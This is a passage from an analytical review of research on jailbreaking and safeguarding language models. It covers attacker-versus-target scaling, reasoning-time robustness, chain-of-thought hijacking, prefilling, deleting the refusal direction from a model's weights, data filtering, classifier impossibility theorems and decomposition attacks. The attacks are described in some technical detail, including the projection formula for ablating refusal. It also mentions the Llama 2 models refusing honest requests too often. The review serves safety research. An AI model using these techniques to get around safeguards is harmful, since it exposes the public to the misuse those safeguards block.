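If s were ½, a defender who used a hundred times as much compute for training would force the attacker to use only ten times as much. The attacker had this advantage at every model size tested. But larger models also raised the whole curve, so Howe and colleagues think defenders could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues. That prediction is a long extrapolation from spam filters, and it assumes the attacker sticks to the kind of attack used in training. In their experiments, the slope was worse for the defender when the attack was new.

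*Risk Under Pressure* (June 2026) compared three Qwen2.5 models on harmful requests and likewise found that the benefit of size varied with the attack. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the results can't show whether the same is true of frontier models.

### More time to reason

A reasoning model writes out its working, often hidden from the user, before it answers. Its developer doesn't have to retrain it to make it reason for longer, as they would to make it larger. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), who worked at OpenAI, tested the effect of longer reasoning on two of the company's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini.

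In one set of experiments, the prompt contained an arithmetic problem and a block of text that the model was told to ignore. The attacker controlled that block and tried to make the model answer 42, add one to the right answer, or multiply it by seven. For any fixed number of many-shot examples in the block, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most settings when the attack was an instruction injected into a web page the model had to read.

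The multiplication goal was an exception. The attack failed when the model did almost no reasoning, succeeded more often when it did a little more, and failed again when it did a lot. Zaremba and colleagues think that with so little reasoning, the model lacked the computation to carry out the attacker's request. If that's right, inverse scaling can be a stage that a model passes through after it can understand an attack but before it can see through it.

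Zaremba and colleagues also had forty people try to jailbreak o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without telling them which level they faced. The testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, between 15.6 and 16.8 at the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest. When the researchers reused successful prompts at levels other than the one they were written for, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. Attempts per success roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest, but the testers still collected all twenty successful prompts they needed at every level.

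Reasoning helped much less in several other cases:

- An automated attacker rewrote harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts for each. It succeeded within a few attempts however long the model reasoned.
- Attackers who could insert arbitrary vectors in place of tokens, much as a computed image does, succeeded almost every time once they could insert enough of them. Longer reasoning did help against more restricted versions.
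- A "think less" attack used 64 examples to make the model cut its reasoning short. It worked well on o1-mini and less well on o1-preview.
- At every level but the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in the median case. Zaremba and colleagues call this "nerd sniping" and suspect that the model was stuck in unproductive loops.

The last result doesn't establish that long reasoning causes failure, because a confusing attack could cause both. The failure on rewritten requests matters more. Zaremba and colleagues attribute it to ambiguity in the rules. If an attacker asks how students plagiarised in the past, a general description of copying without attribution may break no rule, even though the grader counts it as a successful attack. That explanation seems fair for plagiarism, but an attacker wants useful information, whether or not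 the answer complies with a policy. Even a model that reasons perfectly about a rule will let the attacker through if the rule has a loophole, so ambiguous rules limit how much protection reasoning can give.

Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar gains in robustness from more reasoning in open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, but only while the reasoning stayed hidden. When an attacker could see the intermediate steps, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. This may be because forbidden material can appear in the reasoning as well as in the answer, and longer reasoning gives it more chances to do so. They add that hiding the steps isn't a full solution, because attackers may be able to extract them, and a model that calls tools while it reasons exposes part of the process.

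Attackers can also target a model's reasoning. Fortune (2025) reported on "Chain-of-Thought Hijacking", an attack that hides a harmful command among the model's reasoning steps and succeeded more than 80% of the time in some tests on major commercial models.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes an explanation for why reasoning helps in some cases and not in others. It hypothesises that extra reasoning adds more robustness when the pieces of an attack are closer to the model's training data, because the model can then recognise them and work out how its rules apply to the whole. After adversarial training, more attacks resemble what the model was trained on, so it should gain more from reasoning. Reasoning would then partly fix mismatched generalisation, but would help little where the mismatch is greatest.

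### The attacker's skill

These experiments improve the model under attack but mostly keep the attacker the same. In practice, attackers can use better models too. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, examined the capabilities of both attacker and target in more than 600 pairings of models.

They first retrained 22 open models on about 1,500 harmful examples so that the models would agree to act as attackers. Each attacker then used up to four published methods to try to persuade a target to comply with 50 harmful requests, making up to 25 attempts at each. The methods imitate people by using role play, emotional appeals and gradually escalating conversations. The 29 targets included commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects, as a rough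 measure of capability.

More capable models were better attackers and, with some exceptions, harder targets. Success depended mainly on the gap between the two. Panfilov and colleagues convert each exam score p to its logit, log[p/(1 − p)], and define the gap as

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score).

Their median fit for the attack success rate (ASR) is then

logit(ASR) = 1.73 δ − 0.79.

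When the attacker and target have equal scores, δ is zero and the predicted success rate is 1/(1 + e^0.79), or 31%. They also apply the formula to human attackers, whom they give a score of 89.8%. A human's predicted success rate is about 11% against a target that scores 95%, and about 2% against one that scores 98%. They conclude that people will become much less effective at jailbreaking models by hand.

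The forecast holds the attacker fixed. Putting other scores into the same formula shows what it implies when attackers improve as well:

| Situation | Attacker's score | Target's score | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Only the target improves | 80% | 95% | 3% |
| Both improve | 90% | 95% | 11% |
| Only the attacker improves | 90% | 90% | 31% |
| The attacker improves again | 95% | 90% | 62% |

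If attacker and target improve at the same rate, the attack success rate hardly changes. The last two rows describe a model that a company keeps in service while better attackers appear. The model becomes much easier to jailbreak even though it hasn't changed. Panfilov and colleagues therefore advise companies to retest deployed models whenever someone releases a much stronger open model.

The exact percentages are not very reliable. The strongest attacker in the experiments scored about 62%, so every row of the table is an extrapolation. Near 100%, a small change in an exam score makes a large change in its logit, so a few badly written questions could distort the result. New attack methods also shift the curve, as Panfilov and colleagues found when they compared the four they used.

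More seriously, exam scores are a poor measure of safety training. Four early Llama models were so much more robust than expected from their scores that Panfilov and colleagues left them out of the median fit. They suggest that the Llama 2 models refused too much in general and that Llama 3 8B had adversarial training. A developer can evidently make a model much more robust than others with similar scores, though sometimes by making it refuse honest users' requests too.

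Small models can also be trained to attack much larger ones. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024, since updated), a survey, describes attackers with only about a billion parameters that learned to do this through reinforcement learning. A model trained for this one task can be good at it even if it scores poorly on general tests. Panfilov and colleagues note that attackers trained against one target often do poorly against newer ones, which limits the threat but doesn't remove it. In their data, an attacker's success correlated more with its scores in the social sciences than in science and engineering, which suggests that general knowledge isn't the skill that matters.

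### Reasoning models as attackers

In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) used four reasoning models as attackers, giving them a written instruction to jailbreak a target but no retraining. Each attacker held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine target models on each of 70 harmful requests. Three models, two of them also targets, scored the answers. An attack counted as a success only if an answer got the top score for harm, reserved for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow.

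The headline success rate of 97% (68 of 70 requests) counts a request as broken if any of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced an answer. Success rates for individual attackers ranged from 13% for Qwen3 235B to 90% for DeepSeek-R1, and rates against individual targets ranged from 3% to 90%. No target gave a top-scoring answer to more than about 4% of the requests when asked directly, so the high rates came from the attackers' conversations.

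The attacking models relied on flattery, claims of an educational purpose and gradual escalation, all of which people had used before. But the models worked without supervision, so a person who couldn't write a jailbreak can now ask a model to do it. An attack therefore takes less skill and effort, even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed.

Hagendorff and colleagues (Nature Communications, 2026) warn of an "alignment regression" in which each generation of reasoning models weakens the safeguards of earlier ones. The last two rows of the table above describe the same danger. But Qwen3 235B, the weakest of the four attackers, failed for reasons that have little to do with exam scores. It kept revealing its strategy to the target, and sometimes dropped its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 often stopped once it had succeeded, in some cases because its refusal training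 took effect. An attacker could avoid that problem by retraining the model first, as Panfilov and colleagues did with theirs.

The capability studies include few of the newest models. The commercial models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and the open model families in the size experiments are older still. The main effects probably run in the same direction in newer models, since the mechanisms are general, but the numbers may differ.

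### More attacks, better odds and greater harm

"Easier to attack" can mean that attackers have more methods to try, that each method works more often, or that a successful attack does more damage. Greater capability changes all three, but not necessarily in the same direction.

Greater capability clearly gives attackers more to try. GPT-4 could read base64 where GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't, long contexts made room for hundreds of examples, and reasoning gave attackers a process to shorten or derail. But individual known attacks have often become less likely to work, as role play did between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and as most of the attacks on o1 did. These two changes can cancel out. Suppose an old model is open to 28 techniques that each work 10% of the time, and its successor is open to 56 that each work 5% of the time. If the techniques fail independently, an attacker who tries them all succeeds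 with probability 1 − 0.9^28, or 95%, against the old model, and 1 − 0.95^56, or 94%, against the new one. A company that tested only the original 28 would measure an improvement, but an attacker willing to make more attempts would succeed about as often as before.

The damage from a successful attack depends on what the model knows and what it can access. A jailbroken model from 2023 might produce a confused recipe that an expert would recognise as useless. A better model may produce one that works, which makes it a more attractive target, as Howe and colleagues point out. Prompt injection can also do more damage when a model has more access. Suppose a user upgrades her mail assistant, and the chance that a planted email succeeds falls from 10% to 1%. If she trusts the new assistant enough to connect it to her bank account as well, and a successful attack now costs her more than ten times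 as much as before, her expected loss from each such email has risen.

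## Whether training can remove a behaviour completely

If a planted email works 1% of the time instead of 10%, the mail assistant's owner is better off, but a complete fix would have to reduce the rate to zero. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) claim to prove that no training method is safe if it makes an unwanted behaviour rare without removing it altogether. Their proof is mostly Bayes' rule, so readers can check which premises the conclusion depends on.

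### A prompt as evidence

Before it reads any prompt, a language model assigns some probability to every possible text. Wolf and colleagues split this distribution P into two parts:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ produces badly behaved text and P₊ produces well-behaved text. The model writes as if it first chose between them at random, picking P₋ with probability α. Refusal training makes α smaller.

A prompt changes the weights. If the bad author would be more likely than the good one to have written it, the prompt is evidence that the bad author is at work, and Bayes' rule gives

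odds of P₋ after the prompt = [α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(prompt) / P₊(prompt)].

The proof also requires that P₋ stay bad whatever the prompt, and that the two parts be distinguishable, so that each further sentence typical of P₋ raises the logarithm of the second ratio by more than some fixed amount β on average.

Suppose α is one in a million and each sentence the attacker writes multiplies the odds of bad behaviour by ten. The odds are one to a thousand after three sentences, about even after six, and a hundred to one after eight. If the developer trains the model until α is a thousand times smaller, the attacker has to write three more sentences to reach the same odds.

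The theorem puts the sufficient length at

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) sentences,

where ε is how close the model's average behaviour must come to that of P₋, on a scale from −1 to +1. With ε at 0.01, the example gives 6 + 2 + 0.6 = 8.6, or nine sentences.

Some common precautions only lengthen the prompt an attacker needs. A system prompt full of good behaviour is evidence for P₊, so the attacker must add text in proportion to the system prompt's length. The model's own refusals earlier in a conversation have the same effect. If the software generates n answers and returns the best-behaved one, the attacker needs another (log n)/β sentences. In the example, choosing the best of a thousand answers adds three sentences.

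Wolf and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from 2023. Nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable and prompted the chat model with text sampled from the copy. It began to turn disagreeable after about three sentences, roughly as their estimates of α and β predicted, and a protective system prompt delayed this by about one sentence. But the result may not hold for behaviour much more serious than an unpleasant personality, such as explaining how to make a weapon.

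They also found that β was about five times larger in the chat model than in the same model before safety training. From this they conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

### Whether real models fit the premises

The mixture premise by itself assumes very little, because any distribution over texts can be split in two, for instance by where the training text came from. The important premise is distinguishability, which is much easier to doubt.

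Developers train chat models on conversations in which the assistant declines a manipulative user's request. These conversations are well-behaved text, so they belong to P₊, which therefore gives manipulative user messages a higher probability. Another manipulative sentence is then only weak evidence for P₋. Suppose the first sentence multiplies the odds of P₋ by 10, the second by √10, the third by the fourth root of 10, and so on. The product never exceeds 100, so an α of one in a million never rises above about one in ten thousand, however long the prompt is. Wolf and colleagues show that the theorem still holds if the evidence per sentence fades slowly, provided the total grows without limit.

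Whether a given model has such a ceiling is an empirical question. Many-shot jailbreaking kept getting more effective as attackers added examples, which suggests that if the models of 2024 had a ceiling, it was not a low one.

In one sense α can't be exactly zero, because the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities gives every token a positive value, so every harmful text keeps some probability. Random typing also has some chance of producing every text, so this shows little about the model. The theorem needs a coherent source of bad behaviour that a prompt can bring out.

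The usual training objective provides a better reason, through its penalty for drifting from a reference model. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, point out that this penalty keeps alive every harmful answer the reference model could have given. At the optimum, the probability of an answer y is proportional to

π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/λ),

where π₀ is the reference model, r is the reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. If a harmful answer scores ten points below a refusal and λ is 1, training cuts its odds against the refusal by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. No finite reward gap cuts them to zero.

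The software that picks tokens often discards very improbable ones, which can make the chance of a bad answer to a plain request exactly zero. Wolf and colleagues reply that this doesn't stop their attack, because the prompt first makes the bad behaviour probable enough that its tokens are not discarded.

### Shorter prompts and outside checks

The theorem does not apply if prompt length is limited, and Wolf and colleagues mention such a limit as a possible guardrail. If the attacker in the example is allowed three sentences, her odds of success are one to a thousand, but with unlimited retries she has an even chance of succeeding within about 700 attempts. A mail assistant also has to read long messages. A million-token context holds about 50,000 sentences of 20 tokens each. If each sentence multiplies the attacker's odds by ten, α would have to be below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ to keep the odds against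 her.

The theorem doesn't apply to safeguard classifiers either, because it covers only what the model itself produces. Choosing the best of n answers fails because the software has to return one of them, but a classifier can block them all. If a perfect classifier could exist, it would reduce harmful output to zero for any value of α.

The theorem therefore shows that an attacker can sometimes reach a behaviour even after training has made it rare, though it doesn't show that this is true of every trained model.

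### What the training data contained

Su and colleagues start earlier, with the model's training text. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as making a cake, and a query, which is the wording around it. The attacker may change the wording but not the concept.

The first result concerns pretraining, the initial training to predict text. If a share h of the prompts in the training data is about harmful concepts, and the model's average error over all prompts is e, then its average error on the harmful prompts is at most about e/h. With an error of 1% and a harmful share of 5%, the bound is 20%, so the model reproduces the harmful material fairly faithfully. With a harmful share of 0.5%, the bound is 200%, which rules nothing out because the error cannot exceed 100%.

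This assumes that the training prompts are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and that the wording of a request affects how likely each answer is but not which answers are possible. It also assumes that harmful prompts come with harmful answers in the training data often enough to matter, which is no longer true if the developer removes those answers.

The second result, under the heading "Jailbreak is unavoidable", concerns the model after safety training. The attacker's chance of finding a jailbreak is at least

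1 − γ × [1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1))].

Here n is the number of possible answers, ε is how far the attacker can shift the answers' probabilities by rewording the request, and a grows with the share of answers that are harmful. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which approaches 1 as its argument grows. Many small shifts in probability add up, as small changes to the pixels of an image do.

The heading overstates the result because the bound depends on γ, which measures how strongly training concentrates models in a region too safe for the attacker to escape by rewording. If Φ is 0.999, the attacker succeeds at least 99% of the time when γ is 10, but the lower bound on her success rate falls to zero when γ is 1,000. Safety training aims to raise γ, and Su and colleagues don't measure it in a real model. They also assume that safety training leaves the harmful answers possible.

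Their remedy changes the penalty for drifting from a reference model. When a training prompt is harmful, the reference model receives the same prompt with a safety reminder in front. This lowered the average attack success rate from 42% to 37% on one standard benchmark and from 28% to 21% on another. The reduction is worth having, since the change takes almost no extra resources, but it is far from removing the behaviour completely.

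### Refusals a few words deep

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared open Gemma and Llama 2 models before and after safety training and found that the effect of the training was concentrated in the first few tokens of the answer.

Suppose training cuts the chance that a dangerous answer opens with agreement from one in two to one in a thousand, but changes nothing after the opening. The model then looks safe when someone asks directly. But if an attacker can get the opening words some other way, the model continues as it would have before training. In prefix injection, the attacker asks the model to start its answer cheerfully. With an open model, she can write the first words of the answer herself, which is called prefilling. In terms of the mixture, α is small, but a single phrase provides nearly all the evidence needed.

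Developers can train a model to keep resisting an unsafe answer beyond its first few tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presents training examples in stages and measures how strongly the resulting model suppresses each token of an unsafe answer. Total suppression was about three times as large as with standard preference training in all three models tested. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of ordinary training has usually faded, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. The models also resisted prefilling better.

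*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) checks the answer as the model writes it. It inserts the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn and reads the model's internal vectors at that point. Those vectors separated harmful answers from harmless ones increasingly well as the answer grew longer, while the vectors of the answer's own words gave a much weaker signal. So a model can continue writing an answer even when its internal vectors clearly mark that answer as harmful.

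### Cutting refusal out

If refusal is a thin addition, someone with the weights may be able to subtract it. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed how. The method averages a model's internal vectors over harmful requests, does the same for harmless ones, and takes the difference, r. Scaled to length 1, this becomes r̂. The attacker then replaces every internal vector h with

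h − (r̂ · h) r̂,

which deletes whatever part of h points along r. On 100 harmful instructions, chat models that had refused nearly all of them mostly stopped refusing. Adding r instead made them refuse harmless requests. The attacker needs no retraining and no cleverly worded prompt.

Newer models still have refusal directions. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracted them from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and added and deleted them as a routine check. But a single direction now seems too simple an explanation of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differed, though the refusals shared a common core. Some components of refusal remained when the researchers deleted a direction. *Minionese* (2026) summarises other work which found that a model's internal signal that a request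 is harmful was separate from its tendency to refuse, and persisted under jailbreaks that stopped the refusal.

A refusal that is spread over several directions in the model's activations is harder to delete, but the model still has the knowledge that the refusal withholds. All of these attacks recover something the model learned in pretraining.

### A model that never learned

The best response to both theorems is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. A long prompt can make a model produce an explanation of something it never learned, but the explanation will be wrong.

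In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to lack knowledge related to biological weapons, and used a public quiz of relatively harmless questions as a proxy for that knowledge. Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two blocklisted terms. In the full version, a small classifier then selected which of those to remove, which added less than 1% to the computation used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining data.

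Choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the quiz's four-choice questions, so O'Brien and colleagues hid the choices and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer. The filtered models then scored no better than chance, and they showed no loss of general ability. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific papers, they still did worse than the unfiltered model. Safeguards added after training usually failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

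The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two graphics cards, so an attacker could easily do more of it. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text would be harder to get than computing time, since the quiz and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to make.

Filtering can be more precise than this. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computation. When they filtered whole documents, the factor was about 30. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams but lost only a little ability in biology and none noticeable in other subjects.

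Rathi and Radford found that, after refusal training, a model trained on data with medical tokens removed entirely refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model did. This result goes against the worry that a model ignorant of a subject couldn't learn to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford suspect that the model only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones.

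*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went further than filtering by training the model, at regular intervals during pretraining, to get worse at medical text. At one billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to bring the model level with an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is about twenty times as many, but still only about 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining.

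### How much fine-tuning resistance is real

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute that missing information explains the tamper resistance in *Deep Ignorance*. Attention multiplies two sets of weights together, so an attacker can multiply one set by 8 and divide the other by 8 without changing the model's outputs. This changes how fast fine-tuning moves the weights.

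They applied this trick to the filtered model and fine-tuned it on questions from the quiz. After 293 updates it answered 69.3% of the training questions correctly, compared with 58.5% without the trick and 68.9% for the unfiltered model. They conclude that the resistance is an artefact of how the weights are scaled.

Rescaling clearly works, but that conclusion is too strong. On questions outside the training set, the rescaled model scored 54%, compared with 45% without rescaling and 60% for the unfiltered model. Each attack was run only three times, so the remaining gap is uncertain. A short attack using quiz questions is also a different test from 10,000 training steps on scientific papers. Rosati and colleagues do establish that knowing what a model never read isn't enough to certify how long retraining will take.

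This matters mainly for open-weight models. Someone who can only type into a chatbot can't rescale or retrain anything, so for that person the filtered model really does lack the knowledge.

One way to remove dangerous knowledge is to train it into a separate part of the network and then delete that part. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) does this during pretraining, and reports that knowledge from dangerous text the labellers missed also tends to end up in that part. Removal is harder for models that already exist. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tried to move knowledge out of a finished model. With the pretraining method alone, the model still scored 68.4% on a dangerous-knowledge benchmark after the deletion, because the original parts of the network still contained it.

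Developers' use of filtering is hard to judge. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading companies mentioned it, but none gave precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives more detail, stating that the model's developer filtered out sexual content and personal data and left tailored detection of individual harms for later.

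### What an ignorant model can still do

A model whose training data was filtered to remove certain information can still use that information if someone supplies it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer given a particular scientific abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the context. Adding circuit breaking, a training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

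A model with a web browser can look up the text. O'Brien and colleagues note that the user could have found it too, which limits how much the model adds. That is less reassuring if the hard part is understanding twenty papers rather than finding them. A company that controls access can make use of this by keeping sensitive documents in a separate library and letting only vetted users' sessions search it.

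A capable model might also work out what the filter removed. A model that has learned chemistry thoroughly can derive some things that weren't in its training data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some French from stray phrases in English documents, and they acknowledge that text can build a forbidden ability without containing any forbidden facts. The filtered models in these experiments had modest abilities and at most 6.9 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence of how far a frontier model could get by reasoning. The developer could filter out more of the neighbouring science, but honest users need it.

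Much harmful behaviour doesn't depend on rare facts. The mail assistant's owner wanted a convincing letter for a fraud, which requires only the ability to write convincing letters. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data, from propensities such as being abusive or trying to comply with a harmful request. Earlier attempts to filter out toxic text sometimes produced models that were easier to attack.

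### Why ignorance can't stop prompt injection

In a prompt injection, the attacker usually wants the model to do something it is supposed to be good at. For example, an attacker might plant an email that instructs a mail assistant to search, forward and delete messages, which is what the owner installed it for. Removing every document about hacking from the training data would not remove these abilities.

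The mixture argument applies differently to prompt injection. For a jailbreak, the developer can try to push α towards zero, because nobody should get the forbidden answer. But a model that handles email must stay very likely to forward mail when its owner asks, so there is no rare behaviour to suppress. Training can only try to make the action depend on who asked and what the owner would want, and filtering the training data does not supply that judgement.

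## Whether a filter can catch every harmful request

A developer who can't train a behaviour out of a model can still use a safeguard classifier to filter prompts, answers or both. Wolf and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out. Since 2023, however, several research groups have argued that no filter can catch everything either.

### Missed attacks and false refusals

A filter that blocks every request misses no attacks, so a catch rate means little without the rate of false refusals. Most filters give each request a score and block it if the score is above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more requests from honest users.

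Because harmful requests are rare, even a low rate of false alarms affects many people. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. Each day it stops 95 harmful requests, misses 5 and blocks about 10,000 harmless ones. For this reason, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compares filters by the share of attacks they catch at a fixed rate of false alarms. It allows a rate of up to 10%, which would mean about 100,000 false alarms a day on this service.

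Another common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a filter scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect filter gives 1.

This trade-off does not rule out a perfect filter. If every harmful request scored above every harmless one, a threshold between the two groups would produce no errors. Most of the impossibility arguments give reasons to think that no filter could compute such a score.

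### Judging what a text means

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that language models read and write computer programs. A malware filter has to determine what a program would do when run. Rice's theorem (1953) states that if some programs have a certain behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can always determine correctly whether an arbitrary program has it. Computer scientists call such questions undecidable.

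For example, suppose a program searches for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture about whole numbers, and erases the disk if it finds one. A filter would have to settle the conjecture to classify this program correctly. A filter that classified every program correctly would have to settle every question of this kind, and no general method can do that.

The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory. Real computers have finite memory, so a program must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, and its behaviour is decidable in principle. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the result therefore "does not technically apply", although working out what a program does can still take longer than anyone can wait.

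Rice's theorem also rules out only a filter that never errs in either direction. A filter may refuse whatever it can't judge. It could reject the program above simply because it contains a command to erase the disk. Compilers for many programming languages similarly reject any program they can't show to be free of certain errors. Some of the rejected programs would have run correctly, but programmers accept this. Such a filter would also refuse some harmless requests, though Rice's theorem doesn't imply anything about how many.

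Glukhov and colleagues have another theorem, which applies to texts of limited length and a filter that checks only the model's answers. It assumes that the model can put its answer into any code the user describes, and that a coded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the user can decode it. For any forbidden answer and any permitted one, such as "See you on Tuesday", there is a code that turns the first into the second. The user might know that code, and the filter can't detect whether she does, so it must forbid "See you on Tuesday" as well. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted answer, so if the filter forbids any answer, it must forbid them all.

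The proof is valid, but it relies on codes that would be no use to an attacker. If "See you on Tuesday" stands for a particular recipe, the codebook has to contain that recipe, so anyone who has the codebook doesn't need the model. Glukhov and colleagues accept that a real attacker would need a code that works without knowing the answer in advance, such as encryption. Encrypted text usually looks like gibberish, which a filter can refuse, although this would also block honest users who want encrypted or compressed data.

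A cleverer code might produce ordinary sentences, but the user would first have to explain it to the model, and a filter that reads the prompt along with the answer could see that explanation. Glukhov and colleagues agree that the theorem doesn't cover such a filter, but object that the filter would have to judge instructions that amount to programs, which brings back the problem of undecidability. They are right, but the filter can refuse instructions it can't follow.

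A developer could avoid the whole problem by letting the model return only answers from a list that people have approved in advance. Glukhov and colleagues mention this option but note that it would turn the model into a large lookup table.

Undecidability therefore rules out a filter that catches every harmful request and never refuses a harmless one. But a final patch could refuse some harmless requests, as long as they are few enough for the system to stay useful.

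### Harmful tasks made of harmless requests

Requests that are harmless in themselves are harder for a cautious filter to handle. The mail assistant's owner, who wants to commit fraud, could ask for a polite notice that a supplier has changed its bank details. Honest suppliers send such notices all the time. Her request is part of a fraud only because she isn't the supplier, which the text doesn't show.

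In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful task into requests that are each acceptable, then combines the answers. Glukhov and colleagues described this in 2023 under the name "mosaic prompts". In their example, a user asks for pieces of code in separate conversations and assembles them into a program that secretly records what somebody types. They also describe an extreme case, in which a user extracts a forbidden text one bit at a time. This is possible if the filter permits even two different answers, because one can stand for 0 and the other for 1. A page of 2,000 characters at 8 bits each would take 16,000 questions, and a filter on prompts might detect what the questions were about.

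Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires the user to know which parts to request and how they fit together. For example, a user who gets the letters of the alphabet from a model can't spell out the recipe for a poison without already knowing it.

Attackers can get some of the missing skill from a second model. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, paired a strong model that refuses harmful requests with a weak one that accepts them. The strong model does the difficult but harmless parts, and the weak model does the easy but harmful ones. They tested this on 300 tasks that each required working code with a deliberate security hole. Claude 3 Opus refused to write such code, and Llama 2 70B rarely could. When Opus wrote secure code and Llama then added the hole, the pair succeeded 43% of the time, compared with about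 3% at best for either model alone.

The gain was smaller for a weak model that could already do much of the work. Mistral 7B succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with help from Opus. GPT-4 judged whether the code worked without running it. All of these models are now old.

Newer models are also vulnerable to decomposition. For *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) wrote 50 multiple-choice questions about biological dangers that weak models got wrong and well-guarded models refused. GPT-5 answered 1% of them correctly when asked directly, and the best of four jailbreak methods raised this to 19%. With decomposition, a weak model that could consult GPT-5 on harmless-looking subquestions got 45–51% right. The 1% figure exaggerates the gain, because refusals counted as wrong answers and even guessing would have scored higher. Against Gemini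 2.5 Pro, which refused less, ordinary jailbreaks worked slightly better than decomposition, so decomposition seems to help most against the models that refuse most often.

Decomposition isn't a jailbreak in the sense used here, because the model never produces anything that its developer trained it to refuse. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, Opus wrote only secure code. Decomposition is therefore evidence that people could misuse a model even if every jailbreak were fixed, but not that jailbreaks are impossible to fix.

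### The cost of limiting what answers reveal

A developer could try to limit how much an attacker learns from all the answers together. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure this by the attacker's confidence in the right answer to a forbidden question. If her confidence is p before she consults the model and q afterwards, the leak is

q × log(q/p).

An attacker whose confidence rises from 25% to 90% gains 0.9 × ln 3.6, or about 1.15. If it rises from 0.1% to 0.9%, she gains only about 0.02, because she still knows almost nothing.

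They then describe a defence that is certain to keep the leak below a chosen limit. It returns the model's answer with some probability and otherwise returns nothing. The probability is the permitted leak per answer divided by the largest leak any answer could cause. Suppose the largest possible leak is 1, and the developer will tolerate a total of 0.1 over 100 questions. If the answers leak independently, each may leak 0.001 on average, so the model can answer only one question in a thousand, even for honest users.

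This defence is deliberately crude. Glukhov and colleagues also prove a less discouraging bound that applies to every defence that limits the leak. How useful the model remains depends on how closely an honest user's questions resemble an attacker's. Someone planning a holiday need not lose anything, but a microbiologist may lose a great deal, because she and the attacker want to know many of the same things. In such fields a developer can't stop every leak without also failing honest specialists, unless it has some other way to tell who is asking.

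### Watching a conversation or an account

Each request in a decomposition attack looks harmless, but the requests may not look harmless together. Brown and colleagues cite people who applied for remote jobs under false identities and used language models to write cover letters and answer interview questions. A filter that saw all of one applicant's requests might detect several life stories that contradict each other.

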